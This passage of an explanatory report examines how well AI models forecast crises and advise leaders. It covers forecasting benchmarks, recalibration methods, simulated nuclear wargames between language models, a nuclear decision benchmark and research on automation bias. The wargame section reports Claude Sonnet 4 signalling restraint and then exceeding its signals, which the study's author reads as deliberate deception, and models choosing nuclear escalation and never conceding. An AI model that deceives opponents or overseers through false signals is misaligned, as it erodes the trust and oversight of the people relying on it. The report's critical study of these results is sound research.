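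Rankings in the Cup depend on how many questions a forecaster answers as well as on skill. In the spring 2026 edition, a bot that Metaculus had built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd against 1,130 people, and also 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches but accepts that machines are now close to skilled humans. Judging by the ForecastBench and Metaculus results together, that seems right for the best specialised systems on public questions with clear answers.

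Li and colleagues tested six models without search tools or other aids, giving them only the text of each question. The four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later events, a small improvement on the 0.216 that a constant base-rate forecast would have scored. Newer versions did no better than older ones. The researchers treated every event after June 2025 as new to the models, but they list training dates as late as January 2026, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models may therefore have seen some of the answers, which makes the modest scores even less impressive.

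Only 34 of those later questions concerned geopolitics. On them, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored a much worse 0.229. With so few questions, about five confident mistakes would account for the whole difference, so choosing a model for crisis warning based on these scores would be largely a matter of chance.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked models whether deaths from armed conflict in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level, which is much closer to a question a president would ask. The test had 660 cases in 22 countries. In the four countries with the most English-language coverage per violent event (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases and so missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. In the seven least-covered countries, Meta's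 Llama-3.3-70B answered yes in all 210 cases, 53 of which were escalations. Each model seems to have associated a fixed answer with a type of country.

A simple statistical formula caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, using recent casualty figures and no information about which country they came from, but it also raised about 17 false alarms. The comparison is uneven because the language models received only a country's name and a date. When Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompt, GPT-4o caught three of the five, but its overall performance became much worse. Both models were old by 2026, and the best current systems might well do better. The failure still matters because an answer that never changes can look accurate for years in a country that is usually quiet.

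### Recalibration

If a system's errors are consistent, engineers can correct its confidence figures afterwards. The usual method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by a constant before the software turns them into shares. The labels in the Orland example had raw numbers of 4.2, 1.2 and 0.5, which gave the launcher a share of 0.93. If tests showed the scores to be too high, an engineer might divide by 2, and the launcher would still be the top label but with a share of 0.72.

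Platt scaling does a similar job for forecasts. It converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds, multiplies that by one constant, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the method improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Many winning bots also cap their forecasts, for example at 95%, because misreading a single article can otherwise lead a bot to make a near-certain forecast that proves wrong and cancels a season's gains.

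Mandel and Barnes tried a correction on the Canadian forecasts. They replaced each probability f with

f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

and found that a = 2.2 fitted best. This makes forecasts more extreme, so that 75% becomes about 92%. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the value of a using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so new forecasts would probably benefit less.

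Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to borrow the correction without first studying their own forecasts. The Canadian formula would make an overconfident language model worse, raising a 90% that should be 60% to 99%. They also point out that experienced readers may already be making their own adjustment. A minister who has learned to read this office's "75%" as "nearly certain" would adjust the corrected figures a second time unless told about the change.

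Recalibration also does not change discrimination. The formulas adjust the confidence scores but keep the cases in the same order, so a system that ranks an exercise above a real attack will still do so afterwards. And the engineer needs many outcomes from cases similar to future ones, which are not available in a crisis.

### Why a good average may fail in a crisis

Because crises are rare, a system's average calibration can hide poor calibration in crises. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts, of which 990 are on routine matters and perfectly calibrated. The other ten are about crises, and they are the only ones the president uses. In each of these, the system gives a probability of 90%, but the events happen only 60% of the time. These ten forecasts add at most 0.003 to the overall expected calibration error (ECE), so the system's score would still look excellent.

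Crises also differ from one another. The figure of one attack in twenty Veskan mobilisations depends on all twenty being comparable, but some may have been annual exercises and others may have taken place under a different government. Li and colleagues found some evidence that novelty matters. On later events, the Claude models did worse on heavily traded questions than on obscure ones, a pattern that was absent for earlier events. In tests by Michael and colleagues, models were most overconfident on the hardest tasks, whereas the Canadian analysts became more cautious on hard questions. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason to trust a machine's 90% less in a crisis than on an ordinary day.

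Unlike the weather, Veska can learn what Orland's software looks for and act accordingly. Orland's own response also changes the outcome. If the president mobilises after a warning, the warning will count as a false alarm if Veska calls off a planned attack, and as a hit if Veska attacks only because Orland mobilised. A leader therefore needs two conditional forecasts, one for if Orland mobilises and one for if it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that researchers there still rated them below superforecasters on conditional questions.

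Even a record made up entirely of crises would usually be too short to estimate a system's hit rate precisely. Suppose Orland's system has issued ten warnings and an attack followed eight of them. Its estimated hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. In the American vocabulary, that range extends from "unlikely" to "almost certain". A system with a true hit rate of 60% would get at least eight hits in ten warnings about one time in six. With 80 hits in 100 warnings, the interval would shrink to about 71% to 87%.

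The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, but ten warnings during one long confrontation provide much less information than ten warnings from separate crises. A count of warnings also leaves out attacks that came without one. Waiting for more data is impractical. If one Veskan mobilisation in twenty ends in an attack, Orland would have to go through about 200 mobilisations to observe ten attacks, and its software and the Veskan government's behaviour would have to stay the same throughout.

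## How do AI models judge an opponent in simulated crises?

Real crises are too rare to show how well AI models judge a hostile government, so researchers have had models play through invented ones. A simulation provides a complete record of what each side predicted, announced and had decided to do, which intelligence agencies almost never get. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used such records to compare three language models' forecasts with their opponents' moves. The models often predicted each other fairly well, but some of their worst errors came near the end of a game, when a losing opponent was running out of time.

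### A nuclear crisis with a model on each side

Payne, a professor at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The invented states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other has a much larger army, 347 warheads and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable.

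Each turn has three steps. In the reflection step, the model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict. In the forecast step, it predicts the opponent's next move and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. In the decision step, it writes a public signal announcing what it will do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides move at the same time. According to Payne, a model receives its opponent's signal only on the following turn, so the signal cannot influence the model's move on the current turn and can only build or damage the opponent's reputation.

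The 30 possible moves form a ladder from complete surrender (−95) to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities (1000). Between them are a return to the starting positions (0), all-out conventional war (100) and a tactical nuclear strike (450). The models received the descriptions without the numbers. The side on the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Payne also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15% chance of being replaced with a move one to three rungs higher. Only the side whose move was replaced learned that this was unintended.

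### Forecasts and signals

| Model | Average forecast error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Own actions within 50 points of own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 66% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 59% | 11% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 51% | 8% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, while Gemini tended to predict more aggression. When the models underestimated an opponent, their average error was large, at 135 points for GPT-5.2 and more than 170 for each of the other two.

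The accuracy measure is more lenient than it looks because the gaps between rungs vary so much. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it falls within 50 points of the actual move. Artillery exchanges on the border score 60 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a forecast of shelling would count as accurate even if the opponent chose all-out war. Claude's average error of 85 points is the distance from large military exercises (40) to an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125). Payne also does not report how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy reflects any understanding of the opponent.

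Payne recorded a confidence level with every forecast but reports accuracy only by model, so the paper does not show whether forecasts marked "high" came true more often than those marked "low". Someone could calculate this from the code and results, which he has put online. His excerpts suggest that written caution is a poor guide to cautious behaviour. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

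Claude's signals predicted its actions fairly well at low levels of tension, but poorly as tension rose. When its actions stayed below 200 on the escalation ladder, 84% of them matched its signals. Of its actions between 200 and 500, 70% went further than it had signalled. Opponents did not adapt, although each model received a record of the other side's last five signals and actions. Payne interprets the pattern as deliberate deception, in which Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they rose. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this interpretation. But grouping moves by the severity of the action exaggerates the effect, since a severe action is more likely than a mild one to exceed the signal before it.

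Accidents may also exaggerate how often the models' actions departed from their signals. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, but the program raised the action to 1000, and Payne's turn-by-turn listing gives only the raised figure as the action. If his consistency figures do the same, they count accidents as failures to match a signal. However, accidents changed only 46 of about 650 moves, so they can't explain most of Claude's record.

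The models were poor at recognising opponents' accidents. The prompts invited a model whose move had escalated by accident to consider telling its opponent, but none did, and opponents took the accidental moves as evidence of aggressive character. People also make this mistake of attributing to character what circumstances caused, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto an opponent with a deliberate strategy. But because the game included random accidents, it was reasonable to suspect a lack of control.

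### Deadlines and nuclear use

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. The median of the highest rung it reached in each game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six deadline games. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in deadline games only about 3% of the time, which is suggestive for such a small sample.

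The cause is less certain, because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. The deadline scenarios also had more alarming briefings. In one, the models read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation, and in another that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these sentences as much as to the deadline. However, Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 still tended to hold back in earlier rounds of the pre-emptive strike scenario, where the program did not enforce the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself had an effect.

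Payne reports nuclear escalation as the share of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

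At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games, a figure the press covered widely. King's College London's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, quotes Payne calling the results "sobering". But a game counts towards the 95% even if a model made such a move only once. The category also includes the rungs at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities rather than strikes, so the figure may overstate actual use.

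*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the strongest case against headlines claiming that the models were eager for nuclear war. Accidents in the game could only escalate a move, and they turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into strategic war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic war in the tournament. The critique also notes that no model made moves at or above the tactical level in more than 11% of its turns, even counting accidents. This seems a fair correction, but it does not explain why the models deliberately chose so many of the lower nuclear rungs.

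No model chose any of the eight concessionary options, which ran from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest move chosen was a return to starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a player on a lower rung loses territory and the scoring does not reward peace. Several briefings also warned that backing down would invite further challenges. A real government may gain a great deal from a small concession, so these games provide little evidence about whether a model would recognise an offer of one.

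Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down, either. After 268 nuclear-level moves, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. After moves at the tactical level or above, the rate was 18% according to the paper's main text and 14% according to its appendix. The same scoring rule probably contributed, because opponents lost territory when they retreated from a threat.

### A danger named and then discounted

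In Payne's First Strike Fear scenario, GPT-5.2 faced Gemini. Before either made a move, both leaders received a briefing that intelligence agencies reported "with high confidence" that the opponent was completing preparations for a massive nuclear attack. The briefing also said that whoever struck first would probably survive.

By turn 5, Gemini had concluded that GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out, but that this "crying wolf" might hide the real move to a strategic strike. It still forecast a "nuclear threat" (350), in which GPT-5.2 would target Gemini's forces and demand their withdrawal. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" (950), which prepares a strategic strike and gives the enemy a last chance to yield. The accident rule then turned the warning into an attack on the capital and cities (1000), and the game ended. Gemini's forecast was 600 points below GPT-5.2's choice and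 650 below the outcome. According to a footnote in the paper, GPT-5.2 chose the full attack, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

Payne concludes that Gemini recognised the danger but could not incorporate it into its forecast. A more charitable explanation is that Gemini had to predict a single move. If its reasoning had implied a 60% chance of a nuclear threat, 25% of a final warning and 15% of a full attack, "nuclear threat" would still have been the best single answer, but the forecast would have left out the 40% chance of something much worse. An intelligence summary that reports only the most likely outcome leaves out the same kind of information.

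In a scenario called Standoff Crisis, Claude was close to beating GPT-5.2 on turn 11 of 12. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on earlier nuclear signals, which suggested internal constraints, but that desperation might override them. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850) and won, an outcome that accidents cannot explain.

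In these games, the models described the past accurately and assumed that it would continue. In another scenario, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then, on turn 19 of 20, chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. A common rule of thumb estimates the chance that something will happen on the next trial, after not happening in n trials, as 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 18 quiet turns, that gives 5%, which is sensible if the next turn is like the others. But GPT-5.2 was now losing and had almost no time left. If players in that position escalate this way half the time, the right forecast is 50%, and the 18 quiet turns provide almost no information about it. Orland could make the same mistake by relying on Veska's 19 peaceful mobilisations if Veska could safely wait during each of them but no longer can.

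Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint in that game, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. In its final signal, GPT-5.2 announced exactly the strikes it chose, which is evidence against a plan to deceive, although Gemini could not have read the signal in time.

First Strike Fear also shows how differently models can treat a statement of confidence. One state's profile rates its intelligence about the opponent as "moderate with significant gaps", which contradicts the briefing's "high confidence". Claude, playing that state against Gemini, cited the lower rating on the first turn and chose to return its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, playing the same state against GPT-5.2, chose strategic war on turn 4. By then, according to Gemini's reasoning, GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons, so the two decisions are not directly comparable.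 Still, within four turns, a warning that neither side's actions had justified at the start had nearly become self-fulfilling.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions instead of long games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published it in August 2026. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concern escalation, and the rest are split equally between arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country faces the decision and adding sentences about the danger. They put each prompt to each of eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

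In the escalation scenarios, which have no correct answer, a model recommends one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

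The answers were the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
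| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A leader would normally see one answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, the leader has a 20% chance of receiving that recommendation, with nothing in the text to show that the other four runs gave different advice. Engineers can make a model's answers more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it picks words, but that would hide the disagreement between runs without resolving it. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

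The models' recommendations varied more with the country than with the wording. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers the researchers reviewed by hand, a quarter of those written for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models were advising these states, not predicting their behaviour, but a model asked what North Korea will do next probably draws on the same associations. In Nemkova's earlier test of conflict forecasts, older models gave one fixed answer for a whole group of countries.

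Sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. GPT-5.2 also played in Payne's tournament, where it reached the tactical level in every deadline game. It looked much more restrained when answering a single question than when losing a game with a deadline, although the measures differ because one counts single answers and the other counts games.

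### Earlier wargames and newer models

Three studies from 2024, all discussed by Jensen and colleagues, set expectations for this field. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and, according to Payne, failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt or just rerunning it changed the models' decisions.

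Newer models are clearly inconsistent in the same way. Their escalation depends on the format, as GPT-5.2's two records show. Payne's models wrote distinct and mostly accurate descriptions of one another, so newer models seem better at telling opponents apart.

None of the 2026 studies repeats the comparison with experts. The closest is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which gave six recent models and groups of students the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17 to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students little more often than chance. This does not mean the models were wrong, since the students were not a standard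 of good judgement.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, yet their explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models, by contrast, reasoned about deception constantly. His prompts asked them every turn how closely the opponent's signals matched its actions, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The prompt's questions could therefore determine whether a machine-generated assessment considers that Veska might be bluffing.

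### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics, and some of his more striking comparisons rest on single games. When Claude played itself, nuclear use began on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In both games, each side rated the other as highly credible, so believing an opponent's statements does not by itself produce restraint. But the games used different scenarios, and either might have gone differently if repeated.

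The assigned roles are also a problem, because Payne told whichever model played the second state that its leader was cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, and models in that role described their unpredictability as a strategic asset. He replies that each model played both sides and kept its characteristic style, and that identical briefings led different models to very different choices. This is good evidence that the choice of model affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without an assigned personality or in another language. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

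Newer versions have also replaced the models in the tournament, as Payne expected, so his scores are not a sound basis for choosing between products from the same companies. His warning that a model can appear restrained until the situation changes may stay relevant for longer, because a short safety test would be unlikely to reveal this behaviour.

Payne's models were players trying to win, whereas an adviser has to tell the president of Orland what Veska will do. The forecast step comes closest to an intelligence assessment, since each model completed it before choosing its own move. Even there, the opponent was another language model choosing from a fixed menu, under rules that rewarded escalation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that its simulated players mirror human decision-makers or states, and the same caution applies here. Fixed menus also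 exclude much of what a good adviser would propose. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across the whole sample, the alternatives the models wrote often combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tested models in a situation closer to the adviser's. It gave them the public news available at 11 moments in the Middle East conflict of 2026, between 27 February and 6 March, and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The fighting began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome. In several early cases, some models predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were most reliable on economic pressure and material constraints, and less consistent on political signalling, unstable leadership and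 the interaction of several governments. They first predicted rapid containment, then moved towards predicting a longer war as reports came in. The study covers only one conflict and was not intended as a forecasting benchmark, but inferring Veska's intent would depend on the subjects where the models were less consistent.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that predicting outcomes is the wrong benchmark and that AI is more useful for mapping the paths a crisis could take. Gemini's fifth turn against GPT-5.2 gives that argument some support. Its written reasoning included the path to a strategic strike, which a reader who received only the forecast would have missed.

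## How do leaders and their advisers read machine confidence?

Readers misunderstood confidence levels long before machines produced any. In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies told the government that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that agreed the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer shook the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

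Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the board. They had approved the sentence with different odds in mind, ranging from about 20% to 80%. The policy staff could not have read the estimate correctly, because the board had never agreed on a probability. It was the 29th estimate the office had produced in about five months, and he wondered how many of the others the board had approved with the same unnoticed disagreement.

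Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five terms. "Almost certain" stood for 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" for 75%, give or take about 12. Colleagues whom he called "poets" resisted because they preferred the looser language of ordinary speech. Kent conceded that they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and don't notice when a term has been chosen carefully. Machine-generated assessments have the same problem. Orland's engineers could make their language model keep to the official meaning of "likely", but a president who had never seen the scale would still read the word in his or her usual way.

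Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. "Likely", which Kent listed as a synonym for "probable", may therefore be one of the better words in the Orland line. "Possibility" is one of the worst. Kent's first rule was never to attach an adjective to it, because "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" suggest odds without stating them. The British scale breaks this rule with "realistic possibility", which a minister who has not learned the official range could easily take to mean 15%.

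### A president with too many numbers

Using numbers solves the vocabulary problem, but widely differing estimates can still confuse a leader. Drawing on published accounts, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a March 2011 meeting at which US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chances as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of the others said around 80%, and a few said 40% or 30%. President Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". He concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

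Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a set of estimates always implies a single probability, whether or not anyone states it. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally credible, the implied probability is their average, 69%. To reach 50%, Obama must have given the low estimates extra weight. Yet the lowest came from a "red team" whose job was to doubt the evidence, which is a reason to give it less weight. Without it, the average is 78%. The team leader who gave the 95% estimate may have been too attached to their own findings, and leaving out that estimate as well gives 70%. All three averages are well above 50%.

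Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest two habits that could explain the difference. People tend to fall back on 50/50 when a question is complicated, and they adjust probabilities towards caution when the evidence is ambiguous. Whether caution means a higher or lower number depends on the question. Someone hoping to find bin Laden lowers the odds to avoid disappointment, while someone afraid of an attack raises them to avoid being caught unprepared. A president of Orland with the same habit would read an ambiguous warning as more alarming than its author intended. They think caution should affect how people respond to a 30% risk, but not the estimate itself.

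The advisers had also confused likelihood with analytic confidence. The wide spread of their estimates showed that the evidence was thin, but they expressed this as competing probabilities. One account of the meeting says that most people put their "confidence level" at about 80%, although they were estimating how likely it was that bin Laden was there. Analysts and decision-makers in general often struggle to define "confidence" at all, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

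Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said that was true of the Abbottabad debate, but it may not be true when a machine gives one of the estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but a person who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the imports and the exercises are independent pieces of evidence, the calculation runs as follows. The starting odds are 1 to 19. The imports multiply the odds by 8.1 and the exercises by 12.7, so the combined odds are

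(1 ÷ 19) × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4 to 1,

or about 84%.

Suppose that the 30% comes from Orland's imagery software and the 40% from a language model that was given the software's output. Both estimates rest on the same satellite pass, so combining them as if they were independent would wrongly raise the estimate to 84%. The president cannot tell whether that figure or the 35% average is closer to the truth without knowing what evidence each estimate used.

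### Do figures make a guess look scientific?

Many intelligence officials avoid numbers because they fear that readers will mistake a guess for a measurement. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials at two advanced military education programmes and 3,017 members of the public surveyed online. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department.

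In the first experiment, participants read proposals for military action, including a raid to free hostages. Some read the probabilities in words and others as percentages. In one version of the raid, the hostages were "likely" (or 65% likely) to be in a particular compound, and if they were there, special forces were "very likely" (or 80% likely) to get them out alive. Participants rated their support for acting, and for waiting until they had more information, on seven-point scales.

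The numbers made people more cautious. Among the 199 officials who read only this version of the raid, average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the public, numbers reduced support for action by an average of 0.45 points across all the scenarios. The other 208 officials, who also read about a drone strike and military aid, were more willing to wait when they saw numbers, but their overall support for action fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Their support fell by 0.92 points on the version of the raid that both groups of officials read, so the effect may depend on the kind of decision.

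Friedman and colleagues leave open why this happened. One possible reason is that readers can multiply numbers. With a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, a rescue attempt has a 52% chance of success. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds much better than 52%. However, caution is not always right, because waiting can also lead to deaths.

These results are good evidence against hiding numbers from officials, but they may not apply to figures from a machine. Every participant read that the analysts considered their judgements subjective and based on incomplete information. A percentage from software usually comes without that warning, and readers may take it for a measurement. To test this, researchers would have to give officials the same figure twice, once from an analyst and once from a machine.

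A second experiment in the same study found that people can judge probabilities less accurately when they have to express them as numbers. The 208 officials, and another group from the public, estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages chose more extreme values than those who picked from seven verbal terms, and their Brier scores were 14% worse. The loss of accuracy was concentrated among the weakest forecasters, and the difference was not statistically significant in the better half of the officials. An analyst who has to turn a machine's result into their own percentage could therefore add overconfidence.

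*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found overconfidence on a larger scale, among some 2,000 national security officials.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident, perhaps because managers reviewed their work. An official whose judgments are not reviewed in this way may see nothing wrong with a machine that reports 90% confidence.

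### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice from a machine, as Orland's duty officer would have done by forwarding a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

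Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. They suggest that automation bias gets more attention partly because AI errors now tend to look plausible and because people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction.

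Better machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The accurate system can still be the better choice. Suppose it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 alerts and its trusting users catch only one, while a poorer system makes 100 mistakes and its wary users catch 80. Nine mistakes get past the users of the accurate system, compared with 20 for the poorer one. The danger for Orland is that the nine may cluster in unusual conditions, such as a crisis, after users have lost the habit of checking.

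Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. That seems too strong, because some models' stated confidence is a poor match for their accuracy. Even a sensible reader would struggle with a system that gives 90% confidence when it should give 60%.

### Who relies on the machine too much?

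In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for both too much and too little reliance on algorithms. Participants first tried to identify a military target on their own, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants relied too much on the algorithm if they gave up a correct answer for its wrong one, and too little if they kept a wrong answer despite its correct advice. The human analyst served as a comparison because some people follow advice from anyone.

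People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, while those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overrate their competence. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how much participants trusted AI in general, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

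Given this pattern, a short introduction to AI might teach a wary president just enough to trust it too much. The experiment cannot show whether this would happen, because people who know more about AI also differ in other ways, and nobody tested the same participants before and after a briefing. The experiment's task, identifying an object, is also much closer to finding launchers than to judging what Veska intends.

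In the most relevant recent experiment, conducted in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets showed less bias and better-calibrated trust in the algorithm. They could plausibly have done worse, because officers learn to value speed and may delegate too much to a system that offers it. The reasons to expect them to do better were that West Point teaches its cadets about AI and that they know they may one day use such systems in combat.

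Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Timing could also explain it. Horowitz and Kahn released their study in 2023, so the public had taken the test about two years before the cadets, who therefore had more time to see chatbots make mistakes. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows what training could achieve.

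### Long explanations

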